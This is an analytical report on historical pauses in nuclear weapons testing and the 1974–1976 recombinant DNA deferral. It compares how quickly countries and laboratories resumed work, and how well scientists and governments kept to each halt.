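The 1962 total was three times that of 1957, the last normal year before the moratorium. Two programs produced most of it. Operation Nougat, the underground series in Nevada, began with Antler and ran to the end of June 1962, and a similar series followed it. Operation Dominic, the Pacific series, ran from April to November 1962 and accounted for 36 of the 39 tests in the right-hand column. Aircraft dropped 24 of its devices near Christmas Island.

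Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests*, attribute the peak to a rush to test before the expected treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They count 98 tests in 1962, because they include two joint tests with Britain, and another 29 in the first half of 1963. Their explanation fits Dominic well, but it doesn't explain why more than half of the 1962 tests took place underground, where the treaty still allowed them. The laboratories may have feared a complete ban, which the two sides were still discussing. The laboratories also had almost three years of untested designs and a new way of working.

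Before the moratorium, the United States tested in separate campaigns, with months of preparation and rest between them. From September 15, 1961, it tested year-round, and it continued to do so after the number of tests peaked in 1962. The yearly number fell by half after that peak but still averaged 46 from 1964 to 1969, over 40% more than in 1957. The Soviet Union, by contrast, returned to its 1957 rate.

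Whether American testing returned to its earlier trend depends on the starting year used to measure that trend. The yearly total doubled between 1951 and 1957 but more than tripled between 1952 and 1957. Growth at the slower rate would have produced about 57 tests in 1962, and growth at the faster rate about 102. The actual total was 96. The later yearly average of 46 was below both projections, so testing leveled off after its large return instead of resuming its growth.

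Britain's return was much smaller. According to the Arms Control Association, it carried out seven tests in 1957 and five in 1958, but none in 1961, two in 1962 and never more than three in any later year. The later tests were all held jointly with the United States in Nevada, under a cooperation agreement from August 1958, so Britain had no reason to rebuild a test site of its own.

### Failures at Johnston Island

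The drops at Christmas Island used a familiar method and went smoothly. The high-altitude tests at Johnston Island, a small American base farther north, were much harder. Planners wanted to launch warheads on missiles and explode them near the edge of space, partly to learn how the explosions would affect radar and incoming warheads. Several launches failed, destroying both the missile and the nuclear device on the pad or in the air, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States Nuclear Tests* (1990).

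One test, Bluegill, took four attempts. After earlier failures, the task force planned to resume in late September using the Thor ballistic missile, with two smaller rockets as alternatives. Then the National Security Council postponed all high-altitude shots until after an American astronaut's flight, because an earlier explosion in the series, Starfish, had suggested a possible hazard in orbit. The flight also needed a tracking ship that was essential to Bluegill. On the night of October 15 the Thor failed again, apparently because of its guidance system. The task force's commander, General Alfred Starbird, nearly gave up on the missile.

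The alternatives had problems too. Nike-Hercules, an Army air defense missile, destroyed itself nine seconds into a trial flight on October 21 and failed the same way the next day. Engineers suspected that the island's many radio transmitters were drowning out its tracking signal. Strypi, a rocket from the Sandia weapons laboratory, worked every time but was too inaccurate for Bluegill. With the council's deadline of about November 1 approaching, the task force went back to Thor, and on October 26 Bluegill finally succeeded.

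The next shot, Kingfish, went up at the last opportunity of the night on November 1 and used the last Thor missile on the island. For the final shot, Tightrope, the crew switched off most of the island's radio equipment so that a Nike-Hercules missile could fly. Tightrope exploded late on November 3 (November 4 Greenwich time) and was the last American nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

The task force completed all five high-altitude shots, but it lost warheads and was delayed by months. Starfish also gave incomplete results because the instrument packages for measuring its X-rays were hard to keep in position. The four colleagues who finished Ogle's book blame the Pacific troubles on the collapse of staff and equipment during the moratorium. That can only be part of the explanation, because missile-borne tests were difficult even for experienced crews, and the causes the book gives are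 faulty guidance and radio interference rather than forgotten skills. The loss of the old planning staff may have left less time to find such faults before a launch.

### Weapons designed without tests

The moratorium didn't stop the laboratories from designing weapons or the military from adding them to its stockpile. Most of the weapons that the task force tested at Christmas Island performed well. In the epilogue, the four authors warn against taking comfort from these results, because underground tests in the following years exposed technical problems in several weapon types. They believe that a large part of the stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s if the moratorium had continued.

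They rely mainly on Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, who spoke to a House panel in September 1985. Thorn admitted that his laboratory had certified weapons without testing them because it trusted its calculations too much. When the laboratory later tested them, some worked and some did not. He also recalled that the laboratory had lost many people from its weapons program.

Thorn's admission of his own laboratory's mistakes carries some weight, but he made it while arguing against a new moratorium that the Soviet Union was proposing that September. Neither he nor the epilogue gives the number of faulty designs or describes the faults, which may be secret. The claim that some designs failed is credible, but the claim about a large part of the stockpile rests on the judgment of people who opposed a ban.

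More surprisingly, the epilogue gives the planners little credit for the quick restart in Nevada and describes the survival of a skilled staff as "a fortuitous result of other influences". Activity fell sharply after 1958 and then recovered as the laboratories found other work, so the country was better prepared in late 1961 than it would have been a year or more earlier. How much capacity survived a halt therefore depended on what work people found during it, as well as on its length.

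The authors disagree with Ogle on one point. They write that construction and support capacity had almost entirely dispersed or gone into storage by 1961, but Ogle's chapter on the moratorium describes the Nevada contractors as still at work. Both may be right if the contractors kept small experienced teams and had to hire the rest. In September 1961, the site's planners did ask for more workers and more housing for them.

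### The 1963 treaty and Safeguard C

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which American and Soviet representatives signed on August 5, 1963, outlawed nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It had little effect on the number of American tests, which fell only from 47 in 1963 to 45 in 1964. Four of the 1963 tests were surface trials of what would happen to nuclear material in an accident. Norris and Cochran note that all the other American tests since November 9, 1962 had been underground.

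The tests became less powerful after the treaty. Of the roughly 180 megatons that the United States exploded in all its tests, about 141 went off in the atmosphere, almost all between 1952 and 1962. The treaty let the laboratories test as often as they liked, but only in places where very large explosions were difficult. Betts estimated in 1961 that underground testing also cost about twice as much.

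The U.S. government kept some underground tests secret after the 1963 test ban treaty, so the public record understated American testing for thirty years. The 1990 edition of the U.S. Department of Energy's list shows 29 American tests in 1964 instead of 45, which made it look as if testing fell by about a third in the year after the treaty. In December 1993 the department disclosed 204 more tests, and the apparent drop nearly disappeared.

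During the Senate hearings, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with the 1961 resumption of testing in mind, made their support for the treaty conditional on four safeguards. The third, Safeguard C, committed the government to keeping the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly. The others covered strong laboratories, a vigorous underground testing program and better monitoring of other countries' tests.

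For some years the government took Safeguard C seriously. The Air Force equipped several large jets as flying laboratories, modified B-52s to drop test devices, and kept a fleet of sampling aircraft. A special wing at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico ran realistic exercises with laboratory staff, many of whom had worked on Dominic. The program was meant to preserve the ability to test in the atmosphere, as Rover and Plowshare had unintentionally done for testing in Nevada.

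Kennedy had doubted that this could work, saying in early 1962 that a free society could not keep top scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and that the laboratories could not stay alert on standby. His prediction took about a decade to come true. As a return to atmospheric testing looked less and less likely, the money went to other programs, and even the safeguards' strongest supporters in the Senate turned to more urgent matters. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support, President Gerald Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the promise, and the program effectively ended.

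Officials applied the lesson about substitute work again in 1978, while the Carter administration was negotiating a complete test ban. The administration decided that any ban should last only about as long as the 1958 moratorium and should allow very small nuclear experiments in Nevada, which would have kept the weapons staff in practice. Atmospheric testing had no such work to sustain it, and by 1985 the government had transferred much of the land to other agencies and much of the equipment was obsolete. According to the epilogue, the military no longer knew how to run such tests.

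## Later pauses in nuclear testing

The Soviet and American surges of 1961–1962 followed the same moratorium and encouraged each other, so they count as little more than one case. Governments paused and resumed testing several more times before 1996, but no later resumption resembled those surges. The table shows Arms Control Association figures for the yearly number of tests by four countries around the later pauses.

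| Year | Soviet Union | United States | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 27 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 1985 | 10 | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| 1986 | 0 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| 1987 | 23 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| 1988 | 16 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| 1989 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| 1990 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1991 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 1992 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 1993 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1994 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1995 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1996 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

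### The Soviet pause of 1985–1987

On July 30, 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop testing from August 6 until the end of the year, and would extend the pause if the United States also stopped. He wanted to end testing altogether. The day before his announcement, President Ronald Reagan had invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure the yield of an American test, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Reagan wanted better ways to verify the limit of 150 kilotons per test that the two countries had agreed in 1974. In December the White House called a complete ban a long-term objective, to follow deep arms cuts and better verification.

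Gorbachev extended the pause three times, once after the Chernobyl reactor accident in the spring of 1986. The United States kept testing. On February 5, 1987, the Soviet Union declared its pause over for that reason, and it carried out a test on February 26, a restart lag of three weeks. (The Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the end of the pause to October 1987, but 23 Soviet tests could hardly have fitted into the last months of that year.)

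The Soviet Union carried out its 23 tests of 1987 in about ten months, a yearly rate of 27, the same as in 1984. The test program had evidently kept its capacity through eighteen months without an explosion. But testing never went faster than before the pause and soon slowed, with 56 tests from 1985 to 1989 against 116 in the previous five years. The Soviet Union made up none of the tests it missed, although it had made up all those it missed during the 1958–1961 moratorium.

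Several differences from 1961 help explain this. The Soviet Union had not hurried to test before the pause, conducting only ten tests in the first seven months of 1985. Its designers probably had a smaller backlog, because the pause was about half as long as the earlier one and came when hydrogen bombs were no longer new. The 150-kiloton limit also ruled out very large explosions.

Gorbachev still wanted a test ban, and a burst of explosions would have undermined his case for it. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate limits on testing in stages. A year later, Soviet and American scientists attended explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of measuring yield. The United States had never stopped testing, so the Soviet resumption gave it little reason to speed up. It carried out 14 tests in 1987 and 15 in 1988.

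The pause probably did not cause the later decline. American testing fell from 18 explosions in 1984 to 8 in 1990 without any pause, as the Cold War wound down. The Soviet decline was steeper, partly because a protest movement in Kazakhstan began opposing the Semipalatinsk test site in 1989. The Soviet Union paused again that November and conducted only one more test, on October 24, 1990.

Britain's return to testing was even quieter. It paused from 1965 to 1974, according to the notes in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. It carried out five tests in the four years from 1962 to 1965 and thirteen in the eleven years from 1974 to 1984, about 1.2 a year in both periods. Because it shared the Nevada site, it still had somewhere to test after a nine-year pause.

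### France's last tests

France suspended its tests in April 1992 under President François Mitterrand. His successor, Jacques Chirac, announced in June 1995 that France would resume, with eight tests planned between September and the following May. Negotiators in Geneva were by then working on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions, and Chirac said France would sign it after the tests.

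The French government wanted to certify a new warhead for its submarine missiles and check the reliability of older weapons. It also wanted data for computer simulations that could replace testing, so the series was partly preparation for ending tests. France set off the first explosion at Moruroa atoll in French Polynesia on September 5, about twelve weeks after the announcement.

France had to finish any tests it wanted before signing the treaty. It carried out six in less than five months, a yearly rate of about 15, compared with six to nine tests a year before the pause. But this final series was so short that France still carried out fewer tests in 1995 than in 1991. At the 1991 rate, it would have carried out about 20 tests during the pause, so the final series made up for less than a third of them.

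China never paused, but it also tested more as the treaty approached, with nine tests from 1992 to 1996 after only four in the previous seven years. Its last test was on July 29, 1996, eleven days before the Geneva negotiations ended. The coming ban therefore explains the bunching of the French tests better than any backlog from the pause does. Both countries strained the treaty talks by announcing that they needed final tests (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*).

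France also came under pressure from protests against its tests. Rioters burned part of Tahiti's airport after the first explosion, consumers in several countries boycotted French goods, and Australia and New Zealand led the diplomatic opposition. Chirac ended the series in January 1996, after six of the eight planned tests, and said that France now had the modern deterrent it needed. The protests may have persuaded him to drop the last two tests, but they did not prevent the other six. France signed the treaty that September and has not tested since.

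### Halts that have not ended

The United States carried out its last test on September 23, 1992. Congress imposed a temporary halt that year, in a law that also banned underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the ban no longer applies because India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then. Successive presidents have continued the halt as a matter of policy. Russia has not tested since the last Soviet explosion in 1990. *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (Spaulding, 2026) notes that on January 14, 2026, the world passed its previous longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945.

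The treaty has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, but eight of them have not ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The U.S. Senate rejected it in 1999. The two halts therefore rest on voluntary restraint, as the moratorium of 1958 did, but they have lasted more than ten times as long.

The main technical difference is that weapons laboratories now have a substitute for testing. Since 1993 the United States has maintained its weapons through computer simulation and laboratory experiments. By May 2024 it had carried out 34 subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. American secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that there is no need to resume explosive tests, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026).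 Russia relies on similar methods.

### How long an American test would take

In 1961 the United States needed sixteen days to resume underground testing. Today the official estimate is 24 to 36 months from a presidential order. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Bill Clinton set this timeline in 1993 and that it remains the goal. Because the target has stayed the same for more than thirty years while people with testing experience retired, it is weak evidence of how quickly the country could actually resume testing.

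Estimates of the time needed to prepare a simple test vary widely. A 2022 directive calls for being ready to explode a weapon from the existing stockpile, with limited measurements, within 36 months. The trade publication Exchange Monitor (2025) gives six to ten months. A Pentagon official also spoke of "months" for a quick test with limited measurements (Leone, 2020, *NNSA Could Be Ready for Underground Nuke Test in 'Months'*).

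Regulation may account for part of the gap. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that environmental, health and safety rules would delay a test more than restoring equipment would. The 36-month figure assumes that officials can overcome these legal barriers in time. The president could declare a national emergency and waive the rules, which might allow a much shorter schedule.

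The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons program, has not funded test readiness separately since fiscal 2010. Staff keep their skills through subcritical experiments and other work, much as the Nevada crews did on rocket reactors during the 1958 moratorium. Critics doubt this is enough. Scheber (2025) wants the government to restore the ability to run a fully instrumented test within two years, and set money aside for it. The military paper *America's Nuclear Test Readiness Posture* describes "considerable uncertainty on how quickly, or even if" the country could resume.

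### Threats to resume since 2025

On October 29, 2025, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just announced trials of two delivery systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would not include nuclear explosions. Trump then gave a different account in a television interview (Exchange Monitor, 2025).

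President Vladimir Putin ordered his officials to prepare options for resuming tests, while his spokesman said that Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States tested first. China also reaffirmed its moratorium. In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, which China denied. The treaty's monitoring organization had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. According to Rusten, they were far below the roughly 500 tons of TNT needed for its network to identify a nuclear explosion, so it could not determine their cause.

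American officials have taken few visible steps toward a test. The budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise spending on weapons activities by about a third, to $27.4 billion, but contains no line item for testing (Exchange Monitor, *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item*, 2026). In May 2026 Wright said there was no need for explosive tests but acknowledged that the president could choose to resume them (Salem, *Wright*, 2026). On September 30, NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

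*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by October the administration was also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. Russia's foreign ministry said Russia was observing the moratorium but still called Trump's order a direct threat to it. Calls to resume testing continue in the United States. In November the defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey urged new tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack, according to *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (Bolt, 2026). By early December 2026, thirteen months after Trump's order, the United States had not carried out an explosive test.

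### Conditions for a surge

The next table compares the returns. "Before" is the last normal year and "after" is the busiest year following the halt.

| Halt | Restart lag | Tests before | Tests after | Main rivals during the halt | Ban in prospect at the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, 1958–1961 | a day or two | 16 | 79 | stopped | partial, still under negotiation |
| American, 1958–1961 | 16 days (underground) | 32 | 96 | stopped | partial, still under negotiation |
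| Soviet, 1985–1987 | 3 weeks | 27 | 23 | kept testing | none with a date |
| French, 1992–1995 | about 12 weeks | 6 | 5 | mostly stopped | complete, expected in 1996 |

Pressure from a rival shortened the 1985–1987 pause but did not make the return larger. The biggest surges came when two rivals both paused and then resumed within weeks of each other, each with a stock of untested designs. A coming ban can lead countries to test sooner, as it did with France and China, but it also limits how long a surge can last. With so few cases, and with testing in general decline after the mid-1980s, it is impossible to say how much each condition contributed.

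Simulation reduces the need to test, and it gives the countries with the most test data a reason to keep the halt. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that new American tests would free Russia and China to test too and catch up. Rusten thinks China would gain the most but is very unlikely to test first while the United States and Russia hold back.

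If the United States, Russia or China resumed testing, the situation would resemble 1961 more than 1987. All three have stopped, Russia has promised to answer an American test with its own, and the United States is developing new warheads that some analysts expect to create demand for testing. The first American explosion would probably take much longer than in 1961, unless the president settled for a simple test. Russia and China might need less time, since satellite images from 2023 showed new tunnels, roads and storage facilities at all three countries' test sites.

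## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–1976

In July 1974, biologists deferred some recombinant DNA experiments. Only a few laboratories had begun this work, and the method was about a year old. The nuclear powers, by contrast, had tested weapons for years before they halted, and their tests could be counted. Nobody counted the recombinant DNA experiments that did not take place, so the evidence from this pause concerns its terms, its length and how well scientists kept to it.

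### The technique of 1973

Bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves separately from the main chromosome. The new method used plasmids as carriers, or vectors. A researcher cut a ring open with an enzyme, joined in a piece of DNA from another organism, and put the enlarged ring into a bacterium. The bacterium passed the added piece on to its descendants as it divided, so a researcher could make many copies of a single gene.

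In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, and her colleague Ronald Davis found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves sticky ends on the DNA it cuts, which made it easy to join pieces from different sources. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance, and the gut bacterium *E. coli* copied the combined plasmid. By October they had done the same with frog DNA, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. The bacteria also transcribed the frog DNA into RNA, a step toward making protein. This suggested that bacteria might one day manufacture human hormones.

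Concerns about recombinant DNA began before the method existed. In 1971 Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in some animals, into *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer gene. Berg suspended the work that winter. When Mertz built the molecules in 1972, she sterilized them instead of putting them into bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that this restraint gave Cohen and Boyer the chance to move ahead, because they worked with plasmids rather than a tumor virus. Berg's laboratory lost its lead by halting, but the halt probably did little to delay the field.

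By 1974 other scientists were asking for plasmids, and some planned the same tumor virus experiments that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many of the newcomers were biochemists who had never learned how to avoid infecting themselves (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

### The terms of the letter

Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, at the request of the National Academy of Sciences. Two members wanted a moratorium on a wide range of experiments, while others thought any moratorium would infringe on scientists' freedom to choose their work. The committee agreed to ask scientists to defer resistance and toxin experiments and animal virus experiments, but disagreed about cloning animal DNA, which covered a much wider range of work.

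The wording of *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* reflects that compromise. The two deferred types of experiment were broad. The first included new plasmids that combined resistance to several useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature. The second applied to any animal virus, whether or not it caused cancer.

All other experiments could continue, including most that joined bacterial DNA. The signers urged care with animal DNA because many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumor viruses. The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

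The letter was not legally binding, but the British Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments it listed. A commercial supplier also shipped its enzymes with a printed notice forbidding customers to use them for such work, according to Peterson.

Some research seems to have continued during the pause, since the conference organizers wrote in 1975 of a "more limited conduct of research". Later accounts often describe a halt to the whole field. For example, Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that research paused around the world. Some scientists may have stopped more work than Berg's committee asked, but it is unclear how many did.

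### From Asilomar to the guidelines

The Asilomar conference brought together 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers from February 24 to 27, 1975. Some participants hesitated to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium would become a permanent ban. Others expected governments to ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested ranking experiments by risk and matching precautions to the risk. The British biologist Sydney Brenner also suggested breeding weakened bacteria and vectors that could not survive outside a laboratory. On the final evening, the lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for accidents.

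The participants then agreed to end the general deferral, with four levels of safeguards. By the next day, according to Distillations, an NIH committee had adopted interim rules based on the conference statement, so federally funded laboratories could resume work.

NIH took another sixteen months to settle the rules. The committee's first full draft, in the summer of 1975, was looser than the Asilomar terms, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. The committee tightened the draft in December, and NIH held a public meeting on it in February 1976. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, later recalled a warning that scientists were "close to mutiny" as they waited. Environmentalists and NIH's general counsel warned of lawsuits if he issued the rules without an environmental review. He issued them on June 23, 1976 and completed the review afterwards. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines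 Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) justifies issuing the rules first on the grounds that hazardous organisms were more likely to escape without them.

The rules combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, through P3, which required ventilated safety cabinets and lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, to P4, an isolated laboratory of the kind used for the most dangerous germs. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, through EK2, a weakened strain that would let no more than about one in 100 million of the added genes survive outside the laboratory, to EK3, an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people. NIH assigned a combination of the two to each kind of permitted experiment.

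The table compares how the main experiments were treated at each stage. It draws on the letter, the conference statement by Berg and colleagues, and Singer (1977), *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*.

| Experiment | Letter, July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975 | NIH, June 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading antibiotic resistance to new bacteria | deferred | allowed with containment, depending on the bacteria | banned if it could undermine treatment and does not happen in nature |
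| Cloning toxin genes | deferred | deferred | banned for the most potent toxins |
| Cloning animal virus DNA | deferred | allowed, mostly in weakened bacteria | banned for the more dangerous viruses |
| Cloning unsorted DNA from mammals | left to scientists' judgment | allowed only in weakened bacteria | allowed with containment |
| Growing more than 10 liters of a culture that makes harmful products | not covered | deferred | banned, with possible exceptions |
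| Releasing altered organisms outdoors | not covered | not covered | banned |

NIH also banned the use of DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, as well as experiments likely to make plant diseases more severe or widespread. Scientists therefore did not regain all the freedom they had before July 1974 when the deferral ended. Asilomar allowed much of the virus work but restricted the cloning of mammal DNA, which the letter had left to each scientist's judgment.

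In a press release, NIH (1976) described its rules as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The rules took effect the same day, but only for NIH's own laboratories and those it funded through grants and contracts. NIH had no legal power over private companies.

### The halt in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own halt just as the national rules arrived. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its biologists objected. After a local newspaper put the dispute on its front page in June 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings. The first took place on June 23, the day NIH issued its guidelines, and two weeks later the city council voted for a three-month moratorium.

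According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the Cambridge moratorium applied to all recombinant DNA work in the city, so it was much broader than the 1974 deferral. The council used its power to protect public health, which also gave it authority over private laboratories. Biologists had waited almost two years for settled rules, and they could work under those rules for only two weeks before the city stopped them.

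The council also set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and reported in January 1977. It accepted the research on condition that laboratories met requirements beyond NIH's, which the city wrote into an ordinance. The board members had no research careers to protect, and they reached a conclusion close to that of the scientists.

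### How long the pause lasted

The length of the pause depends on what counts as its end. Each period in the table starts on July 26, 1974, when *Science* published the letter.

| End of the pause | Length | Restart lag |
|---|---|---|
| Close of Asilomar, February 27, 1975 | 7 months | one day on paper for some virus work, up to 23 months for experiments that needed weakened bacteria |
| NIH guidelines, June 23, 1976 | 23 months | none on paper |
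| End of the remaining bans | more than 30 months | no restart by January 1977 |

The one-day lag is the time until the interim rules let funded laboratories proceed. The date of the first experiment that had been off limits is not known, and many laboratories had to improve their facilities before starting. Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on his laboratory, and it still needed more work.

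The need for weakened bacteria caused a longer delay. By January 1977, according to Singer, NIH had certified one strain of *E. coli* for use with two plasmids, and one weakened bacterial virus as a vector. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, so experiments that required one could not start. The 23-month figure is an upper limit, because between Asilomar and the guidelines a researcher could have used a suitable strain without NIH certification.

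The lag before research resumed is shortest if the pause is counted as ending in June 1976, but scientists had been free to do most kinds of experiment since the conference. Peterson dates the resumption of experiments to after the guidelines, which suggests that some laboratories chose to wait. For the experiments that remained banned, the pause lasted until NIH loosened its rules.

### Work that carried on

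Laboratories kept their staff and equipment during the deferral because it covered only part of their work. Biologists could still clone many kinds of DNA, study the molecules they already had and improve their methods. The deferral did hold up some projects. David Baltimore of MIT, who signed the letter, set aside polio studies that would have used the new technique.

At the time of the conference, other biologists were already trying to weaken bacteria and vectors to make the research safer, and the organizers expected the first weakened versions to be ready soon. This work helped to end the pause, since much of the riskier research could not begin without it.

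Stanford also prepared to profit from the technique. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure on June 24, 1974, a month before the letter appeared, and the university filed for a patent in November, shortly before its legal deadline. Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, and Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, knew that the filing could look bad. He told NIH that the university would try to prevent misuse of the invention, but conceded that the main safeguard was the conduct of scientists.

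Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the first cloning experiments, refused to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. Berg feared that news of the patent would derail the safety talks, and few people in the field knew of it before or during the Asilomar conference. On March 31, 1975, a month after the conference, the patent office issued an initial decision accepting most of the claims on the method. In April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines, Boyer co-founded Genentech to commercialize the method. The pause delayed certain experiments but had little effect on preparations to use their results commercially.

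### Compliance and breaches

The National Library of Medicine reports that compliance was universal, and Peterson's history mentions no breach of the moratorium, but nobody was checking. Scientists probably complied partly because the deferral was narrow, a meeting to review it was only months away, and a few laboratories supplied much of the necessary material. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI. When people who wanted to try the technique called Berg, he asked whether they had thought about the risks.

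The best-known breach came later and concerned the NIH guidelines. In 1977 rumors spread that a California laboratory had broken the rules, and UCSF investigated. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher there, had used the plasmid pBR322 in the belief that it was approved, but NIH had not yet taken the separate step of certifying it. The laboratory was competing to clone the insulin gene. Yi sees this as a sign that neither the guidelines nor the patent effectively controlled the technique once commercial races began. A single case cannot show how common breaches were, but this one came to light only through rumor, so there may have been others.

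Claims of universal compliance also cover only open research. The Soviet Union sent three respected scientists to Asilomar who hid their links to its biological weapons program, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), and the government planned to use recombinant DNA for secret weapons work. It is unclear whether any of that work took place during the seven-month deferral.

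### Self-restraint or a narrow exercise

Many scientists remember the pause as a success. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) attributes four decades of successful self-regulation to researchers' willingness to stop exciting experiments and their openness to other disciplines and the public. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly and that common rules helped the work go forward safely. Baltimore has said that things would have been "a lot worse" without it.

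James Watson, who had also signed the letter, soon regretted it and called the moratorium a "silly emotional response". Later experience suggested that the hazards were small, which supports his view that the delay did little for safety. But nobody knew that in 1974, and scientists gave up little by deferring the experiments to gain time to find out.

Another criticism is that the organizers left out the hardest questions. Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses of the technique. The organizers argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered military uses, but Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that it did not take effect until March 26, 1975, a month after the conference. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time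 and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat, was absent.

The public had little say either. Organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss the social effects of genetic engineering, but did not invite him. They invited Jonathan Beckwith of the activist group Science for the People, who could not come, and turned down the younger member he suggested in his place. The group argued in an open letter to the conference that such decisions required public participation. At the meeting, the law professor Alexander Capron told the scientists that society should weigh the risks and benefits.

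Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves rather than its particular rules. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organize the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that the conference had become a "mythical sort of event". According to Cobb, most molecular biologists at the time took no part in the debate.

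The praise and the criticism are compatible, since the narrow agenda probably helped keep the general deferral short. Berg's committee had asked how to do the experiments safely, and a conference of specialists could give a provisional answer in four days. Containment levels could not settle whether society wanted genetic engineering or who should control it. Cambridge residents asked whether the work should take place in their city at all, and they took about as long to answer as the general deferral had lasted.

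## The growth of recombinant DNA work after 1976

In 1974 only a few laboratories used recombinant DNA. The MIT biologist Alexander Rich estimated in the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* that within about a decade, scientists around the world had carried out between 100,000 and a million experiments with it. More work was done after the pause than before, but this is weak evidence of the pause's effect because the technique was only about a year old when the pause began. The evidence about how the field would have developed without a pause is indirect.

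### The size of the field

Rich's estimate covers a tenfold range, and more exact counts start too late to show the pause's effect. After June 1976, NIH-funded scientists had to register their recombinant DNA projects with the agency. NIH dropped this requirement for about 80% of experiments in January 1980 and for most of the others that November. The full registration record therefore covers less than four years, all after the guidelines, and leaves out most company work.

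Spending figures have a similar gap. *Government Funding of Basic and Applied Research*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), tabulates NIH's biotechnology projects only for fiscal years 1978 to 1982. A count of scientific papers would have a different problem, because biologists soon used recombinant DNA methods as everyday tools in studies of other subjects.

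Federal agencies spent roughly $2.7 billion on biotechnology research and development in fiscal 1987, and NIH provided 84% of it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology*. Federal support had risen every year since 1984. Spending on recombinant DNA alone was lower, because biotechnology also includes other methods, such as cell fusion.

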